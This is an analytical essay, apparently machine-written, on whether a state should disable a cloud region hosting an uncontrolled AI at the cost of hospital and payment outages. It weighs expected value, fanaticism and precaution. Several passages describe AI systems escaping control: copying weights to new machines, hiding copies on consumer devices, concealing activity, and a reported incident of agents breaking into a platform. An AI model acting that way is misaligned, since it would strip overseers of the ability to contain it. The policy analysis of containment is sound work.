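# Weighing a possible AI catastrophe against certain harm to hospitals and payment systems

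## The decision and the terms used to judge it

An uncontrolled AI is a system that operates outside anyone's control. To stop one, a government might have to switch off the computers it runs on, which often do work for others too, including hospitals and payment companies. Switching them off would hurt people immediately, but leaving them on might allow a catastrophe whose likelihood nobody can estimate with much confidence. Weighing these harms requires ethics, law, and considerable factual knowledge about AI systems and data centers.

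### What counts as an uncontrolled AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, gives the most useful definition of loss of control here. Loss of control occurs when one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task, as today's chatbots and agents can) come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. A chatbot that threatens a user is misbehaving, but it falls outside the definition because its developer can correct or withdraw it.

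Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the same wording and bases a response plan on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". If regaining control is impossible, no response will help, and only earlier preparation could have. The dilemma about hospitals is an "extremely costly" case, because people can still regain control but would harm patients in doing so.

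According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people could lose control of an AI system only if it had the capabilities to undermine human control, had a propensity to use them, and had been deployed somewhere that gave it the opportunity. Access to cloud computing is one such opportunity, because the system might start up new machines and copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) onto them. The Report judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. That was before OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, an incident covered in Information Age's *1,200 AI agents went rogue inside OpenAI* (2026).

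*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes loss of control in words close to the Report's, with advanced systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for cases where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. This would include a system that its developer cannot reliably predict but that a technician could still switch off.

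In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing that control comes in degrees and is always relative to somebody, so one party may have lost it while another still has it. For example, State A may have no influence over an AI that a cloud company in State B could suspend within the hour. That AI would not be uncontrolled in the Report's sense, however much it alarmed State A's government.

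### Why hospitals and banks share the same machines

A cloud provider owns large pools of computers and rents them out. Its software gives each customer processing power and storage from the pool and reassigns them as demand changes, so customers seldom know which machine is doing their work. Sharing keeps costs down because a machine that one customer leaves idle can serve another. Providers group their data centers into regions. Each region contains several "availability zones", which TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes as physically separate data centers that back one another up.

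In March 2026 drone strikes damaged three data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region, and noted that Pentagon networks run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. According to TeleGeography, the strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three zones at once, so recovery plans that relied on a second zone failed. Deliberately shutting down a whole region would defeat the same plans.

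Backups in a different region would survive. Amazon said during the Bahrain disruption that many of its customers there were already running their applications from other parts of the world. Those customers had reason to move, and some had weeks to do it. A hospital that learns of a shutdown on the morning it happens has had no earlier reason to move and has no time to do it.

Hospitals depend on these systems to varying degrees. An AWS fault on October 20, 2025 appears to have disrupted at least ten sites of Britain's National Health Service, and hospital trusts fell back on paper records, according to Digital Health News' *AWS outage causes disruption to patient care across NHS sites* (2025). The research firm KLAS interviewed 36 health systems and hospitals and found that more than 80 percent used a public cloud provider but few had fully given up their own on-site machines, according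 to Becker's Hospital Review's *Most health systems haven't left on-prem IT*. A cloud shutdown might cut a hospital off from all its patient records if it has moved everything to the cloud, but might have little effect if it keeps them on site.

The harm can also reach a country that has nothing to do with the decision. SadaPay, a Pakistani payment company, ran its app on AWS in Bahrain. In late March the app stopped working for every user, though debit cards and cash machines still worked, according to Dawn's *Sadapay says app unavailable after Amazon Web Services disrupted in Bahrain* (2026). The computers that a government most wants to stop may also be in another country. An uncontrolled AI would pose this problem in peacetime, and *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, raises it for warfare, where an army's computing power may be in neutral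 states.

Planners already treat such shutdowns as an option. Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they interrupt. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data center. Class 1 includes shutting down "specific compute clusters or cloud regions" and cutting network connections, and Class 2 means widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure such as electric power. Gruetzemacher does not assume that responders will know exactly which machines the AI is using, so disruption may have to be indiscriminate. Containment may also fail, because an adversarial system might have stored copies on consumer devices, ready to restart when the authorities relax their measures.

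### A worked example

Suppose a cloud region in State B hosts an uncontrolled AI. The same region holds the records of 60 hospitals and runs a national card-payment processor. State A is considering whether to disable the region for 72 hours. Assume the outage would kill 100 people and cut the chance of catastrophe by a fifth. These numbers are illustrative and come from no real incident. We use them to apply different ways of reasoning to the same case.

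The shutdown reduces the danger by only a fifth because copies of the AI may be running elsewhere. For example, if there is a four-in-five chance that a working copy survives outside the region, and a surviving copy is as dangerous as the original, then the shutdown removes the danger one time in five and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

The shutdown lowers the chance of catastrophe by a fifth of its starting value, so the absolute reduction depends on that value. If the chance is one in a hundred, the shutdown lowers it to 0.8 in a hundred, a drop of one in 500. If the chance is one in a million, the drop is one in five million. The 100 deaths are the same in both cases. The example does not specify how probable the catastrophe is or how many people it would kill, because people on different sides dispute both, among other things.

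### Proportionality and milder measures

Proportionality requires that an action's harm not be excessive in relation to the good the action can be expected to do. In the example, the shutdown is proportionate if 100 deaths are not too many to accept for a one-fifth cut in the chance of catastrophe. Whether State A could have achieved the same cut with less harm is a separate test, and a shutdown can pass either test while failing the other.

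If disabling the whole region is the only measure that would have any effect, but the catastrophe is extremely improbable and not very large, the shutdown might still be disproportionate. If the catastrophe is instead grave and fairly probable, but a cloud company can suspend the AI's accounts while leaving the hospitals connected, the regional shutdown might be proportionate to the danger. It would still be wrong, because 100 people would die when the company could have achieved the same result without those deaths.

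Alex Sobel's amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill proposes giving ministers powers to order the shutdown either of data centers or of the AI systems that a data center uses or deploys. The narrower order is plainly better if it works. To carry it out, someone must be able to tell the AI's activity from everyone else's, and a capable system might be hiding its activity.

A milder measure will often achieve part of the reduction in risk, and then the two tests have to be applied together. Suppose that suspending suspicious accounts would cause 5 deaths and cut the chance of catastrophe by 15 percent, while the full shutdown would cause 100 deaths and cut it by 20 percent. Compared with suspending accounts, the shutdown would cause 95 more deaths and remove only a further 5 percent of the original chance. State A could reasonably prefer the shutdown to doing nothing, yet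 decide that this further reduction does not justify the additional deaths, so anyone judging proportionality has to state which alternative they are comparing the shutdown with.

### Expected value, risk and uncertainty

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If an outage has an even chance of killing 40 people or 160, the expected number of deaths is half of 40 plus half of 160, which is 100. The 100 lives in the example could be an expected value, in which case 100 might not be one of the possible death tolls. Applying the same arithmetic to the catastrophe gives the break-even probability, which is the probability of catastrophe at which a shutdown's expected benefit equals its expected harm.

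The arithmetic requires probabilities, and some are better founded than others. Economists and decision theorists use the word "risk" when the probabilities are known and "uncertainty" when they are not. A roulette wheel is a case of risk, since anyone can count the slots. Deaths in hospital outages fall in between, because investigators can study past outages, but no two are alike. An AI catastrophe is much closer to pure uncertainty, because there is no series of past cases to count. Expert opinion in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* ranges from those who find human extinction plausible to those who think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities.

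A person can always form a probability, as some decision theorists would reply, because a probability is only a degree of belief. But the resulting number may be fragile. If one adviser to State A puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred and another puts it at one in a million, giving their views equal weight produces an average of about one in 200. The average would hardly change if the more skeptical adviser said one in a billion instead. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much trust the first adviser deserves, and averaging cannot settle that.

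### How certain, how speculative

People who oppose a shutdown often describe the choice as certain harm against speculative harm, but both words need care. If State A disables the region, an outage is certain, but the number of deaths it would cause can only be estimated. When the October 2025 fault slowed several systems at Tufts Medicine, a Boston hospital group that keeps its health records on AWS, the group said clinical care was never compromised, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AWS outage disrupts Tufts Medicine; other health systems unaffected*. Even after the Gulf strikes, The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) noted that it was still unclear whether the damage at AWS had directly caused the outages reported by customers of several large Emirati banks.

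The catastrophe is uncertain, but there is evidence on how plausible it is. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 empirical studies of properties that would contribute to loss of control, using "speculative" as one grade on a scale that runs up to "highly plausible". They graded an AI's ability to copy itself unaided as "speculative" because the two available studies had conflicting results. They graded strategic deception, which had seven assessments, as "weakly plausible", and gave loss of control overall the same grade. The grades describe the quality and direction of the evidence rather than probabilities, and cover systems only up to mid-2025. They still show that some claims are more speculative than others, and that better experiments can change how speculative a claim is.

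The possible catastrophe is still much more uncertain than the harm from a shutdown. The estimate of 100 deaths might be wrong by a factor of five, say, while sincere estimates of the chance of catastrophe could differ by a factor of ten thousand, as the two advisers' did. Opponents of a shutdown are right about this large difference, but there are five views on how it should affect the decision.

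Those who reason by expected value would multiply each harm by its best available probability and disable the region if doing so would prevent more expected deaths than it would cause. On the precautionary view, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage, so State A need not wait for complete evidence. A stricter, more legal view would let State A act only if it could prove that the danger is grave and imminent and that nothing else would avert it. Others hold that some harms may not be traded at all, and that State A may not sacrifice patients who pose no threat merely to reduce the total harm. Some distrust any appeal to catastrophe, because even a very unlikely disaster, if large enough, could seem to excuse any damage.

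## The case for acting on expected value

Governments routinely pay to guard against disasters that will probably not happen. Before New Orleans flooded in 2005, the US Army Corps of Engineers had estimated the annual chance of such a flood at 0.33 percent. *Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner, 2008) converts this to almost 10 percent over thirty years. Few people would object to levees because a one-in-300 flood is speculative. The case for disabling the region in State B applies the same reasoning to a much less familiar danger.

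Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, made the general argument in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He examined four risks whose worst cases could end advanced civilization: asteroid impacts, a chain reaction started in a particle accelerator, climate change and bioterrorism. According to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, Posner held that all four deserve more thought and effort than they get and can be assessed with a simple form of cost-benefit analysis.

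Posner argues that some losses are so large that they remain large even when multiplied by a small probability. He valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion, so even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be an expected loss of $600 million. The $600 trillion figure, which a hostile review in Mises Daily ridiculed, comes to less than $100,000 for each of the roughly 6.4 billion people then alive, so he was hardly exaggerating.

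Posner also thought that people misjudge tiny risks because they have difficulty grasping tiny probabilities. The Harvard Crimson's *The End of the World* relates his example of Russian roulette. Most people would want an enormous sum to accept a one-in-six chance of death, yet would ask for nothing to accept a minuscule one. If he is right, people's indifference to a tiny risk is poor evidence that the risk doesn't matter.

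Healy (2004) notes in *Invading the Moon* that Posner acknowledged his method of putting money values on extremely unlikely disasters is essentially arbitrary when there is little evidence of how likely they are. Healy objected that Posner still offered such methods as a serious guide to decisions like invading another country. Disabling computers in State B is roughly that kind of decision. Counting lives instead of dollars removes one arbitrary step, but State A still has to guess at the probability.

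The probability used in an expected-value calculation has to match the decision. Posner (2006) makes this point about tsunamis in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that planners must compare the annual cost of protection with the annual expected loss, not the total. For a shutdown, the relevant probability is the chance that this AI, in this incident, goes on to cause a catastrophe. Using the chance of any AI catastrophe this century would make almost every shutdown look worthwhile.

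### The break-even probability

Let C be the number of lives lost to the shutdown, L the number lost in the catastrophe, e the risk reduction, and p the probability of catastrophe if State A does nothing. Doing nothing then costs p × L expected deaths. The shutdown lowers the probability to (1 − e) × p, so it costs C + (1 − e) × p × L. The shutdown comes out ahead if e × p × L is greater than C, and the two options are equal when

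p = C / (e × L).

In the example, C is 100 and e is 0.2. If the catastrophe would kill one million people, the break-even probability is 100 divided by 200,000, or 1 in 2,000. If it would kill all eight billion people now alive, the break-even probability is 1 in 16 million. Even if the shutdown itself killed one million people, the break-even probability for a catastrophe that would kill everyone would be 1 in 1,600.

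To use this result, State A only needs to know whether p is above or below the break-even value. One of the two advisers put the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred, and the other put it at one in a million. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, both estimates are above the break-even value of 1 in 16 million, so both advisers should favor the shutdown. If it would kill one million people, the break-even value lies between their estimates, so the first adviser should favor the shutdown and the second should oppose it. I think the best reply to the complaint that nobody can estimate the probability well is that the decision sometimes doesn't require a good estimate.

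The formula is as sensitive to e as to L, which is easy to forget because L is more dramatic. If the shutdown cut the danger by 0.2 percent instead of 20 percent, every break-even probability above would be a hundred times higher.

The case for the shutdown also depends on what State A compares it with. Suspending suspicious accounts, the milder measure described earlier, would cause 5 deaths and cut the risk by 15 percent. With one million lives at stake, it breaks even if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 30,000. Going from there to the full shutdown would cause 95 more deaths and breaks even only at about 1 in 530. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the full shutdown would be better than doing nothing, but suspending the accounts would be better than either.

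### Counting people not yet born

So far L has included only people who are alive now. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that this leaves out most of the loss. He defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth before its time, or permanently ruin most of what that life might have become.

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only the second war would also prevent all the generations that might have followed.

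Bostrom puts numbers on those generations. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 lives of normal length are still to come. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. If people settle space and future minds run on computers, his lower estimate is 10^52 lives. Give that estimate only a 1 percent chance of being right, he writes, and a cut of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times a billion lives. (His inputs actually multiply out to 10^30 lives, which is ten billion times more than he states.)

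The table gives the break-even probability for different values of C and L, with a risk reduction of one fifth throughout.

| Deaths from the shutdown | Catastrophe kills 1 million | Catastrophe kills 8 billion | Catastrophe also prevents future lives, 10^16 in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 16 million | 1 in 20 trillion |
| 1 million | never | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 2 billion |
| 1 billion | never | 5 in 8 | 1 in 2 million |

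The right-hand column depends on Bostrom's stated assumptions that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Someone who thinks we owe nothing to people who will never exist can reject that column and keep the rest of the table. Bostrom replies that other moral views also give reasons to prevent extinction, such as loyalty to humanity's shared projects or a duty to pass on what earlier generations left. Those reasons seem real to me, but none yields a number as large as 10^16.

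Counting future people also changes the estimated harm of a shutdown. Bostrom observes that the indirect effect of saving a billion lives on total existential risk, whether good or bad, almost certainly matters more than the lives themselves. The same must hold for a shutdown. If disabling State B's computers raised the chance of a civilization-ending war by one in a billion, the expected loss would be ten million lives, far more than the 100 hospital deaths. By the figures in the right-hand column, the better option is therefore whichever lowers existential risk overall, which may not be the shutdown.

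Bostrom proposes a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for impersonal moral action and accepts that there are other moral ends. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, reject it even as a rule of thumb. They argue that it relies on a hidden assumption that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best. If many futures lie in between, survival still matters, but so do the values and institutions that become locked in. On their view, a government weighing a shutdown should also consider what kind of emergency power it would be establishing.

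### Whether to wait for more information

State A might also wait a few hours and investigate. To see when waiting is better, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the catastrophe would kill one million people, and a perfect test could show whether the AI will cause it. Acting now would save 200 expected lives and cause 100 hospital deaths, a net gain of 100 expected lives. If State A waits, it will shut the region down only if the test is positive, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance, so expected hospital deaths fall to almost zero.

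However, the danger may spread during the wait, so a later shutdown may achieve less. If it still cuts the risk by 15 percent, waiting has a net gain of about 150 lives and is the better choice. If it cuts the risk by only 5 percent, the net gain is about 50 lives and waiting is the worse choice. The two choices are equally good when the delay halves the shutdown's effect.

With eight billion lives at stake, State A can justify far less delay. If waiting lowered the risk reduction from 20 percent to 19.99 percent, the result would be 800 more expected deaths, while even a perfect test could prevent at most the 100 hospital deaths. Gruetzemacher describes a situation in which delay might lead to many more expected deaths than that. In this "self-exfiltration window," a short phase, a capable system already operates independently but still depends on machines that responders can identify.

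A related argument concerns irreversible outcomes. Bostrom argues that because people are unsure what they should ultimately value, they have reason to preserve their ability to find out and change course. Extinction would end that ability, whereas engineers can switch the computers back on after a mistaken shutdown. This is a good reason to give an irreversible catastrophe extra weight, but a shutdown is only partly reversible, because the deaths of patients cannot be undone.

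Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, finds the same difficulty in climate policy. The buildup of greenhouse gases might turn out to be irreversible and hugely expensive, but so might massive investments in clean technology that prove partly unnecessary. The chance of learning more is a reason to delay whichever step is harder to reverse, provided the delay does not itself let the irreversible outcome happen.

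### The harm Gruetzemacher would accept

Disabling one cloud region belongs to the middle one of Gruetzemacher's three classes of containment. The highest, Class 2, can extend to shutting off electric power. It means accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent an existential outcome, and he expects it to disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

He attaches strict conditions to it. The threat must outweigh the catastrophic harm that the shutdown itself would almost certainly cause. Responders must have verified the threat with extremely high confidence, and the decision must come from the highest political level. He would reserve Class 2 for "imminent human disempowerment", as the last step after monitoring, isolating particular systems and restricting networks. He also advises against automatic triggers in most cases, because a false alarm would do so much harm.

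The bottom row of the table supports Gruetzemacher's demand for such high confidence, despite the low break-even probabilities above it, as long as only the present generation is counted. If a Class 2 shutdown killed one billion people and removed a fifth of the danger, it would break even only at a probability of 62.5 percent. If it killed two billion, no probability would be high enough. Counting 10^16 future lives as well lowers the break-even probability in the one-billion case to 1 in 2 million, and an expected-value reasoner would then have to call Gruetzemacher's conditions far too strict.

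For the two higher classes, Gruetzemacher also proposes a threshold that the damage justifying a measure should be of roughly the same order of magnitude as the damage the measure would cause. If we read this as a rule about expected damage, it suits a measure that is sure to work. But if a shutdown would remove only a fifth of the danger, the expected loss from the AI would have to be five times the harm of the shutdown to justify it.

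His other proposal is to lower C in advance by stockpiling food, strengthening medical supply chains and adding backup power. A shutdown would then be less deadly, and he thinks leaders would be more willing to order one when they should. In the formula, halving the deaths halves the break-even probability. These preparations would help whichever side is right about the AI.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

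Expected-value reasoning becomes stranger as the break-even probability falls. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates this with a dialogue between a mugger and the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who always maximizes expected value. The mugger has no weapon, so he asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a much larger sum tomorrow. Pascal doubts that the mugger will pay, and his doubt grows with the sum promised. The mugger then offers to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life. Pascal gives this only one chance in 10 quadrillion, but the offer is still worth 100 happy days on average, so he hands over the wallet.

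The original example, by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is closer to the decision about the region. According to EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, it involves a mugger who threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. Suppose a stranger telephones State A's government and says that everyone will die unless it disables the region. The break-even probability is 1 in 16 million, and an official might hesitate to put the stranger's chance of being right below that. One sensible answer is that obeying the caller has an equally tiny chance of setting off the catastrophe, so with no evidence either way the two possibilities roughly cancel. This answer fails once there is real evidence, however slight, that favors one possibility over the other.

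*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of Pascal's mugging that doesn't rely on magic. The mugger asks for a pint of beer and bases his argument on plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic but extremely small chances that everyday actions affect humanity's fate. This version is harder to dismiss because its numbers come from the same reasoning that makes existential risk look so important.

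Philosophers call the underlying view fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it as the view that any chance above zero, however tiny, of getting a large enough finite value is better than getting a modest value for certain. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can spend $2,000 on malaria bednets, which would certainly save one life, or on research into an exotic form of computing, which would almost certainly achieve nothing but has a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. A donor who maximizes expected value, and who thinks the value of lives adds up without limit, must fund the research and let the person die of malaria.

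Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is wrong, but argues that avoiding fanaticism is worse. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why fanaticism is hard to avoid. In their example, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. That seems an excellent trade, and so does the next, which offers a hundred years at a probability 0.1 percent lower. After 50,000 such trades, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

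Each trade looked good, but the series as a whole was disastrous. Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond. You can accept the final ticket, which they call recklessness and is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism. You can refuse a trade that offers a vastly larger prize for a trivial loss of probability, which they call timidity. Or you can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Most of the debate is about whether timidity is tolerable, and there are two popular ways to be timid.

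### The price of avoiding fanaticism

One is to hold that value, or the utility a decision-maker assigns to it, has a limit. Near the limit, making an outcome bigger adds almost nothing, so the devil eventually can't make another offer worth accepting. For a shutdown, the limit would have to apply to losses. Suppose no catastrophe can count for more than 100 million deaths. The break-even probability for a shutdown that kills 100 people is then 1 in 200,000, no matter how many future generations are at stake. This would block the mugger's argument and all the calculations that use 10^16.

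But a limit on value makes today's choices depend on things they cannot affect. If value has a ceiling, the benefit of helping people here depends on how many good lives there have been in distant galaxies or in ancient Egypt, because those lives may already have brought total value close to the ceiling. A floor under losses also makes the past matter, with a worse result, since the more terrible history has been, the less another catastrophe would matter. Beckstead and Thomas are especially skeptical of a floor because additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate. Other philosophers have disputed the argument from ancient Egypt, and Wilkinson defends it in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

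Timidity also creates a problem with small sacrifices. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a mechanism that has a 10 percent chance of being activated and would save 1,000 lives if it were. Someone redesigns it to save 10,000, except that one time in a hundred it will save only 999. This is plainly an improvement. The next redesign saves 100,000, or 998 in the rare case that it fails, and so on. After a thousand redesigns, the mechanism saves a vast number of people, or nobody if it fails. At some point, a timid person must reject a redesign that almost certainly multiplies the lives saved by ten and at worst saves one fewer.

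The other popular reply is to ignore tiny probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. This is closer to how officials talk, and it would deal with the stranger on the telephone. But the size of a probability depends on how finely one describes the outcome. A 1 in 2,000 chance of an AI catastrophe may consist of thousands of more specific scenarios, each with less than one chance in a million, and if State A ignored each of them it would ignore the entire risk.

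The outage deaths can be treated the same way. If the region's hospitals serve ten million people, 100 deaths is a risk of 1 in 100,000 for each person. An official who dismissed every risk below 1 in 10,000 could consider each person separately and conclude that the shutdown would kill nobody.

Beckstead and Thomas fix the most obvious of these faults by ignoring the extreme ends of the whole range of outcomes, except to break ties. The revised rule no longer depends on how finely one describes each outcome. But it still needs a cutoff, and a worst case whose probability falls below that cutoff can only break a tie, however many people it would kill.

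*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post responding to Beckstead and Thomas, gives a more relaxed reply. It treats decision theory as a tool that breaks when values are huge, and that people may sometimes set aside without being irrational. This view is attractive because it matches what sensible people do. But it doesn't help State A, whose decision involves eight billion lives, tell whether that number is already large enough for the tool to break.

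### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman, a Harvard economist, arrived at a similar problem using standard economics. His "dismal theorem" concerns how much a society should pay to protect its future consumption when it has only limited experience from which to learn about disasters.

Suppose economic growth follows a bell curve. If economists knew exactly how spread out the curve was, extreme collapses would be too improbable to matter much. In practice they must estimate the spread from a finite number of past observations, and it may be larger than they think. Allowing for this replaces the bell curve with one that has "fat tails", in which the probability of a disaster falls much more slowly as the disaster gets bigger. The value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as people approach destitution, and it rises faster than the probability falls. The expected value of an extra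 unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, and a society that took this literally would give up almost everything today to secure a little for the worst case.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor on consumption, below which civilization in effect dies. The floor depends on the rate at which society would trade consumption for a small reduction in the chance of its own end. If that rate is 1,000 times current consumption, the utility of consumption c in his model is 1,001 − 1/c, where today's consumption is 1. Today's utility is then 1,000, and a 0.5 percent chance of the end lowers expected utility to 995. A guaranteed c of one sixth gives the same utility. Society should therefore be willing to give up five sixths of its consumption, about 83 percent, to remove that 0.5 percent risk.

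If the rate is 100 instead of 1,000, the same calculation gives 33 percent. Weitzman suggests that 100 is about right for an individual life and that the rate for civilization should presumably be much higher, but nobody has a way to measure it. The theorem therefore still matters after one imposes a limit to remove the infinity, because the answer depends on where one puts the limit.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. He also argued, as Bailey reports in *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk*, that the theorem would imply the world would pay $10 trillion to avoid a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. Nobody behaves like that, though Posner would say that people's behavior toward tiny risks is a poor guide.

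Weitzman did not want to freeze all progress. He proposed judging case by case how far the theorem applies, according to how much is known about the worst outcomes. Astronomers know a good deal about asteroid orbits and past collisions, so he worried less about asteroids than about the climate. His list of other possible nightmares included "runaway computer systems", though his intuition in 2009 was that none was nearly as critical as climate change. Under his test, an uncontrolled AI would now be a strong candidate for the theorem, because there is so little experience from which to learn how bad the worst case is.

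He allowed one legitimate exception, which is when solid prior knowledge limits the total damage. The formula C / (e × L) has such a limit as long as L counts only the living, since at most eight billion people can die. The dismal theorem then doesn't undermine the calculation. When L includes future people, the limit might be 10^16 or 10^52, and State A must again choose the number that decides the answer.

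Critics have also made the opposite complaint, that expected value gives catastrophe too little weight. Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010) compared global warming with asteroid collisions that could cause human extinction, and found that expected values favored taking no action to avoid extinction. They proposed a criterion that also limits how bad the worst outcome may be. Someone using it would be more willing to order a shutdown than the break-even formula implies.

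### Whether these objections apply near 1 percent

Pascal's mugging involves odds of one in quadrillions. Most of the objections are much weaker if the chance of catastrophe is about 1 percent. Setting p to 0.01 and solving for L gives 100 / (0.2 × 0.01), or 50,000, so a shutdown that kills 100 people would break even if the catastrophe would kill 50,000. A limit on how bad an outcome can be would change the decision only if it took effect below 50,000 deaths, and I doubt anyone would defend a limit that low.

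Ignoring the risk is no more attractive. Wilkinson cites experiments in which people treated a 1 percent chance as zero. Many respondents in one study considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and subjects in another would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of catastrophic loss. He calls this clearly foolish, and the comparison with New Orleans supports him. The shutdown would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 500, which is somewhat less than the annual chance of the flood but of the same order.

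A worry about acting only once remains. Maximizing expected value works well for someone who makes the same kind of choice many times, because gains and losses average out. At a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, 499 out of 500 such shutdowns would kill 100 people without preventing a catastrophe. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people do not live long enough for such long shots to pay off. Wilkinson answers that gains and losses average out across the decisions of the countless people who affect how well the world goes. For State A this is only partly reassuring, since no collection of governments will order 500 regional shutdowns. Still, people buy fire insurance even though they don't expect enough fires for their own gains and losses to average out.

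The argument for larger shutdowns is easier to defeat. If the shutdown would kill one million people, a 1 percent chance of catastrophe justifies it only if the catastrophe would kill at least 500 million. The argument then works only for a nearly global disaster, and a moderate limit on how much such disasters can count would defeat it.

All this assumes that 1 percent is a reasonable estimate. Bostrom, drawing on work by Toby Ord and colleagues, points out that when an analysis yields a tiny probability, the chance that the analysis is wrong may be much larger. Suppose experts calculate that an AI has one chance in a billion of causing a catastrophe, but there is one chance in 1,000 that they have made a serious mistake and the true risk is 1 percent. The overall probability is then about 1 in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. That is well below the 1 in 2,000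 needed when a million lives are at stake, but far above the 1 in 16 million needed when everyone's life is at stake. Doubt about the experts' calculation can therefore keep a probability from being negligible, but State A would need evidence about the AI itself to raise the estimate to 1 percent.

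## The case for precaution

Expected-value reasoning depends on a probability that State A may have no good way to estimate. The precautionary view is an attempt to decide without one. In 1991, when scientists were less sure than they are today that people were warming the climate, Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations told treaty negotiators that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," he said. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) applies the same argument to AI. If the clearest evidence that an AI can cause a catastrophe is the catastrophe itself, a government that waits for that evidence will act too late to prevent it.

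### The wording of Principle 15

Many treaties follow the wording of Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under this principle, governments facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

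Principle 15 applies to threats of "serious or irreversible damage." The "or" makes the threshold fairly low, since serious damage qualifies even if people could later repair it. A catastrophe that killed a million people would easily qualify. The deaths of 100 hospital patients would also qualify, since they are both serious and irreversible. Principle 15 does not require a government to consider only the larger of two threats.

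The phrase about certainty means that a minister in State A could not refuse a shutdown merely because experts still disagree about the AI. She could still refuse because patients would die, since that reason has nothing to do with scientific uncertainty.

Principle 15 also leaves open how much evidence is enough. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea set a minimum in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion on deep-sea mining, when it held that a state must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even if the scientific evidence is insufficient. The stranger who phones State A's government and warns that the world will end gives no such indication, however many lives he says are at stake. On the scale that Uuk and colleagues use, "weakly plausible" perhaps just meets the standard and "speculative"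 probably doesn't.

A measure is cost-effective if it is the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection. A cost-benefit test is stricter, because the protection must also be worth the cost. In the example, suspending suspicious accounts causes one death for every 3 percent it cuts from the chance of catastrophe, and the full shutdown causes 15. State A can call the full shutdown cost-effective only if it has first decided that the smaller reduction in risk from suspending accounts is not enough, and Principle 15 does not help with that decision.

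States must apply the precautionary approach "according to their capabilities", which the ITLOS judges took to mean the scientific knowledge and technical capability available to a state in the relevant field. A country with large data centers and many AI specialists would therefore have to do more than a country with neither. Principle 15 is about protecting the environment, which is a more awkward limit for anyone worried about AI.

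### Permission, duty and burden of proof

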